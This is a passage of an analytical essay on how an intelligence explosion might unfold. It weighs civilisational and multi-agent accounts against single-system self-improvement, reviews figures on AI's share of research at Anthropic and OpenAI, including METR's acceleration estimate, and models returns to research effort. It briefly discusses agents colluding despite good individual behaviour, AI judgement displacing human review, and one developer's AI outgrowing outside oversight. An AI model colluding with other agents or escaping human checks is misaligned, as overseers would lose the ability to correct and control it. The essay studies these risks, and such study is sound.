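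In a later essay, Drexler credits language models with "a more integrated kind of generality" that lets them understand requests, review results and use other tools. This adds weight to Ngo's 2019 complaint that "service" was a fuzzy term. If a general agent that can run a research project for weeks still counts as a service, Drexler's theory could fit almost any outcome. The theory makes a firmer prediction if it means that AI progress doesn't require any single AI to pass its goals to its successor, choose the successor's training and decide when to replace itself.

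## The case that intelligence grows through groups and institutions

Drexler expects AI to improve through the tools and results that AI systems produce. Other writers give more weight to the groups that make, keep and use those results. They think people became able to build computers mostly by learning to think and work together, and they expect machines to advance the same way.

### Civilization as the system that improves itself

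François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued for this in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes and answers much of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

Chollet argues that a brain can do very little without a culture around it. A clever person raised in the jungle would be "a hairless ape", and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. No one person could build a superhuman AI, and Chollet doesn't think one AI could build a better one. He argues that civilization as a whole will build these systems, and each new AI will contribute to it much as people do now. In his view, civilization has been improving itself for a long time, and better brains won't change the process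 much.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. In those terms, Chollet thinks techne can keep growing while individual intelligence stays the same.

He also expects the process to stay slow. He estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Researchers need more training as knowledge accumulates, and when one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back.

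Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has advanced at a steady pace, but he blames human bureaucracies. He imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold without speeding up their computers. Even if progress became only 50 times as fast, he argues, human brains would have been a serious bottleneck. He also describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as further evidence that human brains combine inefficiently. But a single chess game is a hard test for a group, because choosing a move is difficult to divide into separate jobs.

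The main disagreement is over how much one AI could contribute to building the next. In its reply, MIRI points out that Chollet assumes the contribution would be small. If he is right, improvement will remain the work of a whole civilization. But if one AI could do more research than everyone else, it could still pull ahead of the civilization that built it.

### Whether the explosion has already begun

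Tim Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that an intelligence explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not Good's ultraintelligent machine. He thinks people and machines working together already form such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Software also reorganises programmers' code, translates it into machine instructions and finds errors in it.

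Tyler doesn't expect a sudden jump when people are no longer involved, because machines will already be writing most of the code by then. People will keep reviewing it until they trust the results, and then review it less and less often. This is the most testable part of his essay, because a developer could record how often its staff still check the AI's work.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding describes a very similar system of people and tools, and cites Ramez Naam's example of the chip maker Intel as a self-improving "superintelligence". But Vinding concludes that this system has produced continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion.

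Tyler and Vinding disagree mostly about what to call the process. Tyler traces the explosion back to the evolution of brains, and quotes an estimate that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every 15 million years. If a process that slow counts, we can predict little about what AI will do next from knowing that an explosion has begun. The industry leaders Axios covered in August 2026 also said a threshold had arrived, but they meant only that machines were speeding up their own development.

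### From grain accounts to AI agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also call the explosion "already here", but they have more to say about what comes next. All three belong to a research team at Google, and Evans and colleagues published the essay in *Science* in March 2026. They think the usual picture of one mind raising itself to superhuman intelligence is almost certainly wrong. Their argument from history runs roughly like this:

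1. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat.
2. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it.
3. Writing, law and bureaucracy put shared thinking into institutions, which could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members.
4. Language models learn from the record that all this shared thinking left behind.
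5. So the next leap should come from a larger and richer society, this time made up of people and AI agents.

Their example for the third step is a Sumerian grain accounting system that was in effect more intelligent than the scribe who kept the accounts. He did not understand what the system did for the economy.

Evans and colleagues call the new combinations of people and AI "centaurs". One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people, and someone could join and leave several groups in a day. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could create a group of its own. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually with trillions.

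The history supports this forecast less firmly than the list suggests. Evans and colleagues say no earlier leap was an upgrade to individual brains, but their primate example relies on the theory that living in groups favoured the evolution of more intelligent animals. Brains and social life improved together, so Yudkowsky could use the same example. Writing is a better example because it greatly extended what people could do with much the same brains. The fourth step explains where language models got their knowledge, but a model that learned from a society's records wouldn't necessarily need that society in order to keep improving.

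A society of agents could also have a single owner. The agents could all work inside one company, as OpenBrain's copies do in *AI 2027*, and the explosion would then be contained within that company. Evans and colleagues' argument against a single mind therefore doesn't rule out an explosion inside a single developer.

### Arguments inside one model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas, two of the essay's three authors, also worked on the experiment it relies on. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without this training. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find signs of conversation in the reasoning,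 such as a question followed by an answer or conflicting viewpoints.

The reasoning models' output read much more like people in conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers to them than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to switch viewpoints. On an organic chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own assumptions and considered alternatives, while DeepSeek-V3 never corrected itself and got the answer wrong.

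Gemini also estimated how many "voices" took part, and put the number at seven when DeepSeek-R1 was rewriting a single sentence. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But nobody knows the true number of voices in a model's reasoning, or whether a true number exists.

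Something other than the conversational style might have produced the better answers, so Kim and colleagues tested the style's effect directly. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target from a given set of numbers. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Separately, they trained two small models on solutions written either as a monologue or as a dialogue, and then rewarded them for correct answers.

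| Experiment | Accuracy with less conversation | Accuracy with more conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise pattern, left alone or strengthened | 27.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, after 40 training steps | 28% (monologue) | 38% (dialogue) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after 150 training steps | 18% (monologue) | 40% (dialogue) |

Weakening the surprise pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Conversation also emerged without any examples of dialogue when Kim and colleagues rewarded the Qwen model only for accuracy and correct formatting. The model increasingly questioned and contradicted itself, and by training step 120 it was calling itself "we". It eventually caught up with the version trained on dialogue, so the dialogue helped Qwen learn faster but didn't improve its final performance.

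Evans and colleagues write that conversation "causally accounts for" reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. The interventions support a narrower claim, because they used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, and tested them on an arithmetic game and on spotting false political headlines. The doubling in accuracy also came from strengthening one pattern, surprise, that the researchers had picked out. Strengthening a random conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Surprise may work by making the model check its answers, although Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the gain to habits such as checking and setting subgoals in their statistical analysis.

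The written conversation may not produce the answer, either. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that a model's chain of reasoning often doesn't produce its answer, especially when copies of one model debate. Strengthening a pattern inside the model could change its answers and, separately, its writing style.

Even if the conversation produces better answers, it takes place in one model, with one set of parameters, on one owner's computers. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the model simulates a group or one mind imagining a group, but either would happen inside that one model. The result could even help the case for a single developer pulling ahead, because a company whose model can be used to criticise its own reasoning has less need of outside critics. To support a distributed explosion, Evans and colleagues need evidence that separate systems gain something together that one system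 can't produce internally.

### What institutions add

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, a market or a research laboratory. It can store knowledge after the people who discovered it have left, and it can divide a job too large for one person. Its roles also make members replaceable. Evans and colleagues note that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them.

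Institutions also catch errors. Suppose a researcher's results are wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. After one review, 2% of the results are still wrong. A second reviewer who is just as good and makes independent judgements would reduce that to 0.4%. If the second reviewer always misses the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 2%.

Better organisation could therefore make a group of AI agents more capable without changing any of its models. Social scientists have studied for a century how team size, hierarchy and disagreement affect human groups, but Evans and colleagues say that hardly anyone has applied this work to AI reasoning. If agents found a better way to organise AI research, they could use it to look for further improvements, including in organisation itself. That would be a self-improvement loop, but Evans and colleagues don't estimate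 how much each round would add, so they can't show that the loop would speed up.

Putting many agents in contact isn't enough to start this kind of growth. Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of the future. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied Moltbook when it had about 2.6 million agents, which could post, comment and vote. The agents mostly ignored feedback and barely adapted to the agents they interacted with. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents had no shared memory of who had been influential. This is some evidence that a large crowd needs more structure before it can accumulate anything, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether adding institutions would help.

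### Institutions to govern agents

Developers often train models to behave well by having people rate their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it could work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents would have defined roles and norms, and other agents and people would check their work.

Governments would need their own AI systems. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's AI might examine whether another branch's risk assessments met constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues think regulators with spreadsheets would have little chance against trading firms that use advanced AI. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea in more detail, with explicit rules about who may act, what monitors can see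 and which actions bring penalties.

These checks only work if the checkers are independent. If the labour department and the company both used versions of the same developer's model, the department's auditor might miss the errors the company's system made. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents that behave well individually can end up colluding. And if one developer's AI were far more capable than all the others, no other developer's AI could audit it reliably. The proposal works best if capability is already spread among several developers, so it provides little evidence that capability will be spread that way.

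### General ability from a patchwork

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a network of agents with different skills could become an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single agent does. They call this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, and define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do.

One example is a group of AI agents writing a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines everything into a summary. The group can produce the report even if no agent could do so alone.

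Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to encourage such networks. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers build specialised agents. Shared communication standards then make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. But companies had to reorganise before they got much out of electricity or computers, and a network of agents could stay sparse for the same reason. If connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could instead grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

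The change could be sudden if someone introduced a much better way to assign tasks. It might also go unnoticed, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve. A network that included people would still count as AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs. To keep such networks safe, the researchers propose controls on the markets where agents trade, standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and regulation.

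Part of their case depends on the weaknesses of individual agents at the time, when most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that took a person three hours. Single models have since become much better at long tasks, which makes it more likely that one reaches general ability first. The hypothesis is also only about how AGI arrives. A patchwork of agents could then design a single system that outgrows the patchwork.

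### Would machines need institutions like ours?

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet suggests a reason why past leaps were social. People have nearly the same brain design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have the full set, so natural selection could hardly favour it. Brains therefore couldn't change much in a few thousand years, while organisations could. Developers can change an AI's design in months, so human history is weak evidence about which kind of improvement would be faster when both are possible.

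Chollet could reply that changing an AI's design takes a large group of researchers and suppliers, as well as published science. That's true at present, so better models and better institutions can improve each other. That would change if an AI could do all of the work alone.

Critics also object that institutions are slow. But Bostrom's low estimate of what better organisation can add applies only to human organisations, and Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to communicate much faster than people. One coordinating agent could deal with every member without layers of managers. However, Evans and colleagues want people to stay involved, and people could then become the bottleneck, as Gwern argued about tool AIs. Evans and colleagues could answer that people should build the rules into the agents' protocols in advance, so that most checks run automatically. The mixed society would then depend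 heavily on how well people had written those rules.

The objection about copies is harder to answer. Human institutions exist partly because people die, forget things and can't copy what they know into someone else's head. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn has to start from scratch. Tomašev and colleagues accept that copies of one model would have fewer conflicts and need less hierarchy.

Copies would still need to check their work, because a false result could spread to all of them as easily as a true one. They are also likely to share blind spots. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a small test in which ten copies of a reasoning model debated for three rounds. The share of problems that at least one copy answered correctly fell from 75% to 73%, but stayed at 75% when each copy reviewed only its own answer. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "round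 table" experiment in which giving the AI agents different underlying models was critical to performance.

If AI research also benefits from a mixture of models, a developer would have reason to use its rivals' systems as well as its own. Such a benefit would be better evidence for a distributed intelligence explosion than a conversation inside DeepSeek-R1. But a large developer could train several different models itself and keep the gains in-house.

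## How much AI research AI now does, and how far people direct it

In Bostrom's account, a single project overtakes the world only after crossover, when the system does more to improve itself than everyone else does to improve it. Drexler expects AI to take over more and more of the research while people keep choosing which results to use and how to combine them. The two accounts therefore disagree about something AI companies could measure. Most of the figures these companies have released measure how much work AI does. Fewer show how much faster research goes as a result, and none directly compares AI's contribution with people's.

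### Counting the work

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Tom's Hardware points out that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

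Even an accurate figure for AI's share of code is a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced. If a company's engineers wrote as much code as before and its AI wrote four times that amount, the AI's share would be 80%, even though it had replaced none of the engineers' work. Anthropic gives an example of work by Claude that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years.

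In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of Claude's role in its AI research. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so all of them could be inflated if the models tend to exaggerate Claude's role. A count of tasks also doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

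OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

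Naam examined OpenAI's chart of real research tasks, grouped by how long they would take a person. Even on tasks of under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded unaided on 80% of tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that the rate for July alone was about the same. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours.

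Naam concedes that the comparison isn't like-for-like. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions, while a researcher may give an agent a vague problem and then step in because that's quicker than letting it recover. The intervention might be one sentence or an hour's work. Researchers may also have given the models harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some progress. But the chart is good evidence that OpenAI's models still needed frequent help with everyday research.

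### From more work to faster progress

Because of the bottlenecks that Drexler describes, AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research by nearly as much.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the estimate means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in their thinking and meetings. It considers the literal claim very unlikely to be true.

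METR (2026) has had trouble measuring the gain by experiment. Its first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower between February and June 2025. The tools have changed a lot since then. METR ran a follow-up trial but considers it unreliable because many developers declined to take part, as they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speedup too low.

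Another estimate is based on how much code engineers produce. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Doubling researchers' output wouldn't double the pace of progress unless they had enough computing power to test the extra ideas.

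Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI sped up its research overall were much lower than its staff's estimates of their own productivity. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy for further gains to show up. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

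### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They didn't try out the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

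METR measured the pace using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Claude models rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. An earlier Anthropic estimate, in the safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

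Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The benchmark estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than for a doubling.

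METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That seems right for a single breakthrough, but faster hiring could have a lasting effect.

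In informal Slack polls in October, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave little weight to these staff polls, which employees answered by clicking on emoji.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

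METR and Anthropic disagreed less than their public statements suggested. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its August report was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

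That threshold is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the one to investors is partly a forecast.

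### A doubled pace is not yet crossover

METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how close Anthropic is to crossover. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes 1.2. AI would account for 40% of current progress.

| Current pace, compared with earlier | Amount AI adds, at 80% of the increase | AI's share of current progress |
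|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.24 | 18% |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 40% |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 53% |

These percentages may be too low, because the calculation attributes all of the earlier pace to people, even though Anthropic's staff were already using chatbots and coding agents then. It also assumes that progress hasn't become harder. If it has, people alone would now be slower, so AI must be contributing more than the percentages suggest.

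A more serious problem is that the contributions of AI and people can't simply be added together. In this calculation, removing the AI would slow progress from 2 to 1.2, but removing the people might almost stop it. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

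Bostrom weights effort by its quality, so a person who chooses the right experiment could contribute more than an agent that writes thousands of lines of code. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. In one project, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the measured performance gap, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

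Claude may be getting better at smaller research decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so the improvement is more informative than the 64%.

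People have already handed some of the work of judging results to AI. Claude reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code and decides which coding sessions count as successful in the company's statistics. When Anthropic tested Claude as a reviewer on old code, Claude found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Human review could soon become the slowest step, and Gwern's argument for removing people would then apply to it.

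People also decide who or what gets to use the computers. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next major training run by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify either measure. But if Anthropic keeps to them, a few people can slow the whole loop, no matter how much of the labour AI does.

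Anthropic argues that human judgment may matter less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work, and may learn to choose research problems too. But if AI makes it easy to propose and set up experiments, there will be many more to run on the same computers, and choosing between them will become more important. AI could reach crossover by becoming good at those choices, or by making so many small improvements that the choices no longer matter much.

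### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He argues that something has to generate a signal of whether a system is improving, and change that signal when it stops being useful. For code, an automatic test can often supply the signal. Salvaggio doubts that models can supply one as well for the rest of AI research, and cites an experiment in which agents failed to recognise when an approach wasn't working. He expects copies of one model, left to themselves, to converge on the same ideas.

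This is a good objection to treating progress on checkable tasks as evidence that AI can carry out the whole research process. It is consistent with METR's main finding, because METR describes people using AI to work faster, and those people can still supply the judgment that AI lacks.

The answer to Salvaggio's question also affects when crossover happens. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. If the "self" is one of those models, helping to train the next one isn't self-improvement. If the "self" is the whole series of Claude models and the software around them, METR's 80% guess is an estimate of how much that system has accelerated its own improvement. If it includes Anthropic's staff and data centres, the company has been improving itself since its founding,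 and counting its engineers' work as self-improvement would make crossover much easier to reach.

The second definition is the most useful for testing Bostrom's account because it separates AI's work from that of the people directing it. The third is better for asking whether an explosion would stay within one developer, since people and AI can together produce one that does.

### How to tell that crossover has happened

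A direct test would give three teams the same starting model and the same computing power. One team would be people using AI, one would be people alone, and one would be AI alone. The AI-only team would have to choose its own problems, judge its own results and decide how to use its computers. Each team would then train a new model, and the experimenters would compare the models on tasks that none of the teams had seen.

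If the AI team made more progress than the people without AI, AI would be the better researcher at that company. Crossover would also require the AI team to do well without new research, data or tools from outside, and to keep doing so over several generations of models.

No company is likely to run this test in full. The largest training runs take months, and dividing the computers three ways would slow the company down. The company might also struggle to recruit people for the team without AI, as METR found with its developers.

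A company could more easily test its research decisions. Whenever its staff and its AI disagreed about which experiment to run, it could pick one of their choices at random and record the result. Unlike Anthropic's test of 129 wrong turns, this would include decisions that people got right. If the staff's choices stopped producing better results than the AI's, their judgment would no longer be adding much, even if they still approved the work.

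Anthropic's 14-day rule could also provide some evidence. The company could compare how quickly its research advances just before and just after researchers start using a new model. That would show how much the new model adds beyond the previous one, but not how much all of Anthropic's AI contributes, because the older models would be in use throughout.

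## Whether software improvement alone could sustain an explosion

Suppose AI could do all of a developer's research as well as its best staff do now. Progress would speed up at first, because the developer could run so many AI researchers. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so progress might then slow down.

Whether better software alone can keep progress accelerating affects where an intelligence explosion could take place. If it can, one developer could go through an explosion alone, on computers it already has. If progress also needs better chips, new factories or outside data, the feedback loop has to run through many companies and several countries.

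### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could help build better AI. In the *software loop*, AI finds better training methods, training data and harnesses. In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots produce more chips by mining materials and building and running factories.

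Software has the shortest delays, mainly the months spent training each new model. Smaller changes to an existing model take much less time. Better chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because manufacturers have to adopt it in their factories and then print a large stock of chips. A new chip factory takes years to build. Forethought expects the loops to start in that order, with the faster ones still running when the slower ones begin.

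| | Software only | Software and chip technology | Software, chip technology and chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | Months | Many months | Years |
| Chance that progress accelerates | About 50% | About 75% | About 90% |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 12 | 18 | 23 |
| Who would hold power | Owners of today's AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States | The same owners, plus chip companies in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | All of these, plus much of heavy industry, including in China and the Gulf states |

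These probabilities apply once AI has automated all the relevant work, and they don't account for regulation or conflict. Forethought calls them very rough. Taken at face value, they imply about a 40% chance that AI progress would accelerate only with help from the chip industry or the wider economy.

How much software can improve determines how far a developer could get before it needed anyone else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows down after roughly a thousandfold gain, and the slower loops take over later. The developer would have an enormous lead in software but still depend on other companies for chips. In another scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens the delays in making chips. Power could then end up with one country or even one company.

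The chip production loop would involve customers as well as suppliers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. The income pays for more chips, which earn more income. A developer that grew this way would sell to and buy from much of the economy, so its growth would look much like the kind Hanson expects.

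### How r works

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine a computer that runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computer to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them, so progress has slowed. If it takes three papers, they need only a month and a half, so progress has sped up.

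The second doubling is harder than the first in both cases, so an explosion can happen even if discoveries keep getting harder to make. Rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if discoveries get harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

The *returns to research effort*, or *r*, measures the balance between the two. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *A* is software efficiency and *C* is all the research effort up to now, then

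A ∝ C^r

To double efficiency (*A*), researchers have to multiply total effort (*C*) by 2^(1/r). That means doubling the total if *r* is 1, but increasing it by only 41% if *r* is 2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. Assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast at any given level of software. Each doubling then takes

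2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 100 days. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 135 days | 1,449 days | 5,350 days |
| 1 | The same | 100 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
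| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 89 days | 35 days | 628 days |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 72 days | 5 days | 344 days |

Small differences in *r* matter a great deal because they compound. A thousandfold gain takes nearly 15 years when *r* is 0.7 and less than one year when it is 1.9. If *r* stayed at 1.9, all later doublings, however many, would happen within the following two weeks. That can't happen, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

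Progress can also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Forethought calculates that software would improve about thirtyfold in slightly under a year. A developer might gain a large lead that way without an explosion.

### What the estimates are based on

Nobody has fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate *r* from research done by people. They compare how many times software efficiency doubled over some period with how many times total research effort doubled. If efficiency doubled six times while effort doubled four times, *r* would be 1.5.

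Forethought gathers several estimates of this kind, most of them from the research group Epoch. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of finding the best way to use limited resources), and 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error. For programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle, the estimate is 3.5.

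Eth and Davidson then raise these figures to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the figures leave out most new abilities and some improvements made after a model's main training. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the number of computers stays fixed. These adjustments are large compared with the distance between most of the estimates and 1, and they rest mainly on judgement.

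Chan and colleagues rely on a newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which has central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, and the third starts at 1.07. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, but counting a wider field would also include people whose ideas didn't help.

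Most central estimates are therefore above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. These estimates seem to justify taking a software explosion seriously, but not confidently expecting one.

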